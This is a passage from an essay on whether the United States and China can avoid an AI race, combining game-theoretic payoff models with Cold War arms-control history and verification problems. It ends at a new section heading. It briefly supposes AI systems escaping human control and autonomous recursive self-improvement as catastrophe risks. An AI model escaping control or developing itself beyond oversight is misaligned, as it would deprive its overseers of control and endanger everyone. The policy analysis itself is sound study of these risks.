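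The game the states are playing thus depends on their estimate of the risk, and not knowing the risk doesn't by itself favour restraint. The expected payoff depends only on the average of the probabilities a government considers possible. A government that gives even odds to 0% and 40% should act as if it were sure the risk was 20%, while one that gives even odds to 0% and 10% should race, even though it is also uncertain. Unless governments are cautious enough to give extra weight to the worst case, Kissinger's argument works only if ignorance makes them take seriously a disaster they would otherwise have dismissed.

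Governments could also disagree because some expect a longer race than others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates that a danger of 1% a month adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe in a year. At that rate, the risk would pass 15% after about sixteen months. The paper also separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. A state that stops training still faces the first danger, so the example favors restraint by assuming it is perfectly safe.

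The game changes if it is fairly safe for one state to race but not for two. With risks of 10% and 30%, a state does better to race if its rival holds back (70 against 60), but to hold back if its rival races (0 against −10). This is *Chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks it fits AI better than the prisoner's dilemma, because neither driver fully controls what happens next. In Chicken, a state gains by convincing its rival that it won't stop, so a state may boast that it is determined to win as a tactic, as well as because it believes it.

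### Trusting the other side's estimate

With risks of 20% and 30%, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If the chance that the other state restrains itself is *r*, restraint is worth 80*r* − 20 and racing is worth 60*r* − 10, so the two are equal when *r* is one half.

Each government therefore has to judge what the other believes. Suppose both privately accept the figures of 20% and 30%, but Washington thinks Beijing probably believes they are 5% and 10%. A Chinese government with those beliefs would race regardless of what Washington did, so Washington races too. If Beijing suspects the same of Washington, both end up with −10, although each would have held back if it had expected the other to do so.

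Telling the other side about the danger may not help. A government that privately puts the risks at 5% and 10% gets 80 instead of 30 if it can frighten its rival into holding back while it races. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and its rival has a reason to discount its warnings. Fu Ying expresses a similar suspicion of American motives in her essay. An accident that both governments can examine, or a test that scientists from both countries can repeat, should be harder to dismiss than a speech.

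Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can also sustain restraint, and Kluth credits this with the stability of the Cold War. With risks of 5% and 10%, a state that breaks a pact of restraint gains 20 in that round, but if its rival then races in every later round, it loses 30 in each. Restraint is the better choice if each round has more than a 40% chance of being followed by another. But this works only if the rival notices the breach and can still respond, and there might be no next round if the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest.

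### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, produced a surprising result about ignorance. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

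A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ is large, differences in capability tend to outweigh what a team could gain by dropping precautions.

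Most of the results are what one would expect. The danger rises with enmity, falls as skill becomes more important, and usually rises with the number of teams. But Armstrong and colleagues also compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
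|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows nothing about its position cannot tell whether cutting corners would decide the race, so it weighs a modest average gain against the extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. If every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from close races, because the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes a tenth of the possible precautions and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Still, it is sometimes safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as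 their own than to know only their own. In the third row, with moderate enmity and little reward for skill, the extra knowledge lowers the danger from 56% to 42%, though complete ignorance would be safer than either.

This gives the argument from ignorance some support, but for a kind of ignorance Kissinger said little about. The teams in the model know exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, but not who is ahead. The American and Chinese governments have a rough idea of who is ahead and very little idea of the odds of disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors thought in 2013 that AI developers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers have become less ignorant as the systems improve, which has presumably reduced whatever protection their ignorance gave.

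The model also raises a problem for one of Kissinger's own proposals, that each government show the other some material about new capabilities. If the rivals are hostile and evenly matched, learning how close the race is could lead both to drop precautions. Sharing information about accidents or containment methods would be safer, provided it doesn't reveal who leads. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and his co-authors note that secrecy can obstruct the trust an agreement would need. A disclosure that makes an unregulated race worse could still be worth making if it is necessary to end the race.

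### What newer models change

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse for a team than the victory of a rival it hates completely. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the harm from losing control of superintelligence can exceed the benefit of any victory. In their model, two states either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. One state is ahead, and the result depends on the size of its lead, the winner's advantage, the harm a catastrophe would do and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

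When a catastrophe would be harmful enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other. When the harm would be small compared with their fear of losing, both race, especially if they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the states can face an assurance game or a situation the paper calls "Subversion", which the symmetrical example above cannot produce. In Subversion, the leading state pauses because it expects to win and has the most to fear from an accident, while the state behind races because this is its only chance to overtake. This would mean that the United States' own caution might not be enough, even if it is far ahead.

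Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence makes pausing rational under more conditions, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would win. This is closer to what Kissinger needed than the 2013 result, since the states are unsure about the technology itself. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited now. They expect it to grow because experts and the public have become more worried, but that is only indirect evidence of what governments believe. Their 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys with widely varying answers. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

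*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research. In the paper's "pacing profile", the company behind always races, and the leader races to a chosen distance beyond safety research, then waits for either the research or its rival to catch up. When the companies are level, both pause unless they are too far beyond safety research, in which case both race. This is probably because the danger grows more slowly the further they go, so another step adds little to the existing risk. If so, a pact to pause is easier to keep early in a race than late. Under some conditions, permanent racing is the only equilibrium.

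Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this reasoning to its extreme by considering a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other won't stop. If a state faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it joins or not, the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. In the worked example, it would compare 50 − 200*p* with 20 − 200*p*, and racing would be 30 better however large the loss. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players go ahead despite an expected loss. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger, because the players behave as before but have more to lose. He concludes that smaller disasters would not work as warnings.

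The logic is sound, but it assumes the second racer adds no danger of its own. That is doubtful if pressure from a rival makes the leader cut corners, as in the 2013 model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason for doubt, which is that safety tests are of little use to developers who can't risk stopping when a test goes badly. If a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely, the harm from it no longer cancels out. Tan also assumes that the loser is left with almost nothing, so he suggests sharing the winner's gains and making developers liable for the harm they cause, though it's hard to see who would enforce liability against a great power.

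Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon analyze the choice states face before the race begins. In that model, joint restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. The two findings are fairly compatible and give some support to Kissinger and Allison's wish to settle limits early.

Some models reach a pessimistic answer because of what they leave out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses while its rival continues therefore becomes less secure, and the paper concludes that competition locks the world into a dangerous race. But the formula leaves out catastrophe, so the risk of one could not deter either state in the model. The assumption of two racers also needs checking. According to *Superintelligence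 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If that is right, the United States is choosing whether to race alone, and doing so might prompt China to race too.

### The threat of sabotage

A state can also try to discourage its rival from racing by threatening to sabotage the rival's work. With risks of 5% and 10%, racing alone is worth 20 more than joint restraint. A threat that lowered the expected value of racing alone by more than 20 would therefore remove the temptation to break a pact, even if neither side came to fear AI more.

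Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Kissinger's co-author Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang set out such a scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons faster than others could counter them, and might neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not trust a promise never to do so, and they would also suffer if the state lost control of the system. They would therefore prefer to disrupt the project while they still could.

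Rival states could probably disrupt a bid for AI dominance at present. Frontier development needs data centres too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Rivals would start with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities, giving the other side a chance to back down at each stage. A state that foresees this has little reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a route to enforceable agreements, because they expect the threat of attack to make states more willing to accept inspections. A government that can show its project is harmless gives others less reason to attack it.

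Critics doubt that a government could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. They might also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. If each side fears that the other is about to attack because of such a guess, each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their scheme. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the scheme would work when visibility is poor.

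They propose to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does research fully autonomously and designs its successors. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could approach such a line in steps too small to justify an attack. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis adds that a recursion might be over before anyone could respond. He would rather set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work even if the line is vague. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure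 with nuclear force, and no state has tested that threshold by bringing down the power grid.

The comparison with the power grid is only partly helpful. Everyone would recognise an attack that caused a blackout, even if nobody knew whether it was destructive enough to provoke a nuclear response. With AI, the two governments could disagree about whether the forbidden act had happened at all. Talks could narrow the disagreement, and Hendrycks and Khoja want such talks. But the MIRI essay argues that their plan is circular. The plan uses the threat of sabotage to gain access to a rival's projects, but a state may need that access to know whether to carry out the threat.

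Even well-aimed sabotage might not do enough damage. Developers can restore a training run from an earlier copy and move work to other sites. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects and slowed them down without stopping them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state that gives up its programme loses roughly what it would lose if an attack destroyed it, so it may as well continue and hope the programme survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the state spend resources on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. That would be useful, though a much smaller achievement than preventing a race.

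The most serious objection is that stopping a determined rival might require a government to escalate by threatening targets beyond the AI project itself, which makes war more likely. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and would then be deterred from attacking while the race continued. Hendrycks and Khoja think that graduated steps and clear warnings would make war less likely than it would be in the secretive race they otherwise expect.

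American analysts have begun to consider sabotage by the United States itself. In September 2026 TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* described a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what Washington might do if China first reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities. His options ranged from infiltration and cyberattack to missiles and bombs. Stokes called bombing the most dangerous option and the last one to try, although the headline makes it sound like a recommendation. His scenario at least makes American readers consider the threat from both sides, since any right to sabotage a leading rival would also belong to China.

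Several RAND researchers want to make coming second less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough that a rival who reached AGI first would not gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In the worked example, this would raise the payoff of the state left behind. If that payoff rose from 20 to 40, then with risks of 20% and 30% a state whose rival raced would get 0 by holding back and −10 by racing too, so it could hold back without trusting its rival. With risks of 5% and 10%, the same improvement would not remove the temptation to race alone unless resilience also cut the lone racer's prize from 90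 to below 70.

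## What earlier arms control shows

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some weapons while each was still trying to get ahead of the other. Advocates of cooperation on AI cite these agreements as proof that bitter rivals can restrain themselves. Sceptics answer that most of the agreements covered only what was easy to limit, that the Soviet Union broke one on a huge scale, and that several have since collapsed. Both are right, so this section looks at why some limits held and others didn't.

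### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious arms control plan came first. In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run American wartime research, expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreements could provide security after that. A committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, proposed that a United Nations authority hold all atomic weapons and that no country make its own. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that this version relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June 1946, made it tougher. He wanted an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement that no country could veto, and he wanted the United States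 to keep its bombs until the whole system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their existing ones within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). The proposal had no inspection system to uncover violations, as the University of Groningen's *International atom control urged* points out.

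Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether the Soviets were building one. The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

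Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

### Agreements between armed rivals

In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between the White House and the Kremlin took hours to arrive. The two governments therefore set up a direct teletype link, the *hotline*, in June 1963. There was nothing to verify, and neither side had to give anything up. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft had taken off towards a damaged US ship.

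The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from outside the others' territory, for example by sampling the air for radioactive dust. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the negotiators couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left those tests legal. Public fear of fallout made the treaty popular. Fallout declined, but the three countries went on testing underground for decades, and France and China, which hadn't signed, still tested in the air.

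The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 mainly restricted countries without nuclear weapons. They promised not to acquire any in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks from the five recognised nuclear powers. The IAEA checks their declared nuclear material through *safeguards*, a system of accounts, monitoring and inspections. Graham Allison, Kissinger's co-author, writes in *The National Insecurity of AI* that the superpowers wanted this because each would have liked to be the only nuclear power, but preferred being one of two to being one of many. President Kennedy had predicted 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s, but there are only nine today. The treaty only partly explains this, since American protection also gave allies less reason to build bombs. The treaty also did not stop Iraq from hiding a weapons programme from inspectors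 before 1991, or North Korea from leaving the treaty and testing a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972. Their warships had been shadowing each other closely and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks, and set up yearly meetings where the two navies could discuss complaints. Captains could see for themselves whether the other side was complying, and neither navy had to give up any ships. Dangerous encounters became rarer, and the meetings continued through most of the hostile early 1980s.

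The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide launchers from them. But the negotiators did not limit warheads, and both countries went on fitting several to a missile. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of doing so.

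The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union missile defences at only two sites each, later reduced to one. A country with a good defence might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so defences made both sides more nervous in a crisis. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration combined three aims in this treaty: disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union. Officials could therefore support it for different reasons. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

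These agreements did not require friendly relations. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* points out that Nixon and Kissinger signed them while the United States was fighting Soviet-aligned North Vietnam.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by banning a whole class of weapons, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and letting each superpower's inspectors onto the other's soil. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the legal SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a detector that could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. The United States left the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.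 In 2023, Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* recounts. New START expired in February 2026.

### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States could accept it easily because Nixon had already renounced such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted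 in 1992 that the military was responsible.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under supervision, and inspectors also visit private chemical plants. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria nevertheless used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

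Inspections explain only part of the difference, because germs are also harder to inspect than gas. A laboratory can grow the same organism for a vaccine or a weapon, and it needs only a small sample to start again after destroying its stock. Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the biological convention. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that the inspections would expose its biological defences and its companies' trade secrets without reliably catching cheats.

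### Kissinger and Allison's reading of the record

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison divide past efforts at nuclear arms control into plans that required great powers to surrender sovereignty, which failed, and narrower limits that grew out of shared interests. They put Acheson's proposed UN authority in the first group. They note that even Britain and France, close allies under American protection, insisted on having their own bombs.

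The superpowers had shared interests early on, while both still wanted superiority. Neither wanted terrorists or rogue officers to get hold of a weapon in either country, so they told each other how they guarded their arsenals. Allison writes that when American engineers developed electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing a weapon without the right code, the United States had an interest in the Soviets having similar ones. Later, when neither side could attack without being destroyed in return, each learned to limit itself and looked for ways to get the other to do the same.

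The agreements of 1963 and 1972 fit this account well. But Kissinger and Allison's claim that no great power has ever forgone a threatening technology is too strong. Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, though partly because his advisers thought they had little military use. The great powers have also let international inspectors into their private chemical plants, which is a modest concession of sovereignty.

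The NPT shows the limits of their reading more clearly. Non-nuclear states accepted much of what Baruch had wanted from every country, including inspection of their nuclear industries, while the great powers kept their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were asking others to accept the most intrusive checks. If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, they would have to accept such checks themselves.

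### When inspection is a threat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom limit their arms partly because the inspections that could remove the fear of cheating also endanger the state being inspected. Inspectors who confirm that a base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs inspections open enough to catch cheating, but not so open that the inspecting state would gain more from exploiting what it learns than from keeping the agreement.

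In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other watches. Leaving out the discount for later gains, the state that could arm will keep the agreement without inspections if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state notices an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total the agreement saves the two states, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheating state would gain from having the new weapon instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt.

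Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 10%, S is 20 and k is 1. If the weapon is worth 50, an 11% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, which spies or satellites may provide. If the weapon is worth 150, the chance must be at least 67%, which may require inspectors. If inspections that thorough would also reveal how to cripple the inspected side's forces, there will be no agreement. So people who expect superintelligence to decide everything should also expect governments to demand very intrusive checks before they give it up.

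Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three different settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship takes years to build in an open yard, so spies could check that countries kept to the limit. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on air forces. Britain opposed inspections because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. One minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop trusting the British promise to defend it.

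Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also ran his personal security, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

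During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but later succeeded in SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. Satellites weren't enough for the INF Treaty, because the missiles were small and mobile. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors roaming through American factories. They later proposed inspecting a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership decided that its generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than protecting the country.

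The change on the Soviet side came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. This fits Vaynman's argument, in a 2026 book, that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to try an agreement. States that expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their cases therefore matter, but the danger of inspection didn't necessarily cause all that spending.

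Their theory predicts that arms control will be difficult for AI. Foreign inspectors trying to find out what a frontier model can do might want access to its trained parameters, its training methods and the computers it runs on, which are also what a rival would most like to steal. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a country was complying would avoid the problem in principle, but the Iraqi experience shows why a government might not trust one. Joint research is easier if it isn't secret. The National Interest suggests copying the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which the two blocs founded in 1972. Some officials worried about espionage there, but it never became a major problem because the institute did no secret work.

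### Telling civilian from military uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, start from the fact that almost every military technology is *dual-use*, meaning that it serves civilian as well as military ends. They ask how easily an observer can tell the two kinds of use apart, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, states need closer inspection to catch cheating. If the technology is everywhere, inspectors will see much more than the agreement is about. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found that agreements varied roughly as follows:

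| | Few uses | Used throughout the forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits that states could check with or without inspections | Warships and aircraft: limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953: almost no agreements |

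Nuclear arms control shows how states can overcome one of the two difficulties when they don't face both. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from everything else, so inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no broader security concerns. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they weren't building a bomb.

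Satellite technology, by contrast, became harder to regulate as it developed. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American analysts could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon. By the late 1970s, spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses depended on satellites for many purposes. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. The Soviets wanted the ban to include the American space shuttle, which Washington insisted was civilian but couldn't easily prove harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might disclose too much.

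Vaynman and Volpe offer another explanation for the success of SALT I. In 1964 Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets, so satellites could distinguish them as well as count them. This complements the explanation based on better satellites, since sharper photographs help little if the two kinds of rocket look the same.

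Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control military AI face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign that a system is military may lie deep in its code, and AI is spreading into nearly everything. This warning is serious, but it extrapolates from other technologies. They left out technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, partly because states had rarely had much reason to limit them. Only five of the technologies they studied were both widely used and hard to identify as military or civilian, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which they regard as badly flawed, covered one of those.

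How easily an agreement can be checked also depends on which part of the technology it limits. Coe and Vaynman observe that a ban on producing nuclear material, which takes a few large plants, is much easier to check than a ban on turning it into a weapon, which might happen at any of dozens of military bases. Large data centres are likewise easier to find than copies of a finished model.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments concentrate on how AI is used instead of what anyone may build. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked this way, and a promise between governments to keep AI agents out of each other's power grids would too. They admit that nobody can respond to a violation until the damage is done. That delay may be tolerable for a cyberattack that shuts down a port for a day, but not for an AI system that has escaped human control.

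### Companies, code and speed

Kissinger and Allison named three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments developed the bomb, whereas private companies lead in AI and may neglect the national interest as they compete. AI is digital, and its progress is hard to observe or count. It is also advancing too quickly for negotiations as long as those of the Cold War.

Allison has since given more weight to private control. He writes that companies choose which models to train and which risks to accept, and he calls nationalising the leading American companies "sheer fantasy". However, the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can open private industry to foreign inspectors, at least when the industry helps to write the rules. According to Coe and Vaynman's theory, private ownership could even help, because inspectors in a civilian plant see fewer military secrets. That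 advantage is shrinking as AI companies take on military work. A 2026 paper by the historian Niall Ferguson cites press reports that the US armed forces used Anthropic's Claude in operations against Iran.

Counting is a more fundamental difficulty. The SALT I negotiators limited launchers in 1972 because satellites could see them, even though the danger came from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, such as neutron readings from an SS-20 missile. They find nothing comparable for AI, since the methods for studying a model's inner workings aren't yet conclusive. Compute is at least physical, but a limit on it might fail as SALT I did if developers learned to get more capability out of each chip.

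The objection about speed is strongest against large treaties. The chemical convention took more than a decade to negotiate, and the INF Treaty took six years. But after five years of failed talks, negotiators gave up on a complete test ban and then finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in Moscow. The two navies settled their rules in about seven months. Even seven months is a long time in AI, so governments would do well to agree on procedures that can outlast a particular generation of models, such as regular meetings and rules for reporting accidents.

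### The nuclear analogy in 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Ferguson (2026) calls for AI arms control as the basis for a new *détente*, the Cold War term for an easing of tension between rivals. He compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He likens the bomb to Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious security flaws, some decades old, in widely used software. China had nothing as powerful. Ferguson thinks Beijing could reasonably fear an American cyberattack and might respond by taking control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

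In his view, the Soviets refused to discuss limits until they had caught up, but China needs to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. He wants the two countries to keep anyone else from getting models as powerful as Mythos, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. He also thinks the United States needs restraint for its own sake, since it spends more on interest payments than on defence and has used up large stocks of munitions in Iran.

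His own comparison suggests a less hopeful outcome. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it responded by rejecting the Baruch Plan and building a bomb. Ferguson says Washington shows less self-restraint now than it did under Truman, which would give China even more reason to catch up before negotiating. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. Ferguson's non-proliferation proposal is more promising, because both governments would lose if criminals had such models. But he cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to eighteen months, and the NPT took years to negotiate.

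Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, defend the nuclear comparison more cautiously. They choose it because the dangers are similar in scale, because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and because AI researchers already know the basic ideas. They accept that no comparison is exact and that the time for AI arms control may not have come, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology. For now they see more promise in confidence-building measures. Allison also thinks the differences are more important than the similarities, but still recommends studying the history, because the strategists of the 1940s were just as confused about the bomb as people are about AI.

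Some critics reject the precedent because they think arms control failed even with nuclear weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider critical to their aims. It also accuses the United States of tolerating violations to keep negotiations going, and of observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. It draws on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states can agree on arms control only when they are on good enough terms not to need it.

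Gray's rule is hard to reconcile with the 1972 agreements or with the INF Treaty, which the superpowers negotiated while thousands of their warheads were aimed at each other. The charge about tolerating violations has more support. American officials suspected for years that the Soviets were breaking the biological convention, but they had no right to inspect and achieved little by complaining. They did better with the ABM Treaty. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade it. The Reagan administration publicly called it a violation, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that it was one and agreed to tear the radar down.

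## How compliance could be checked

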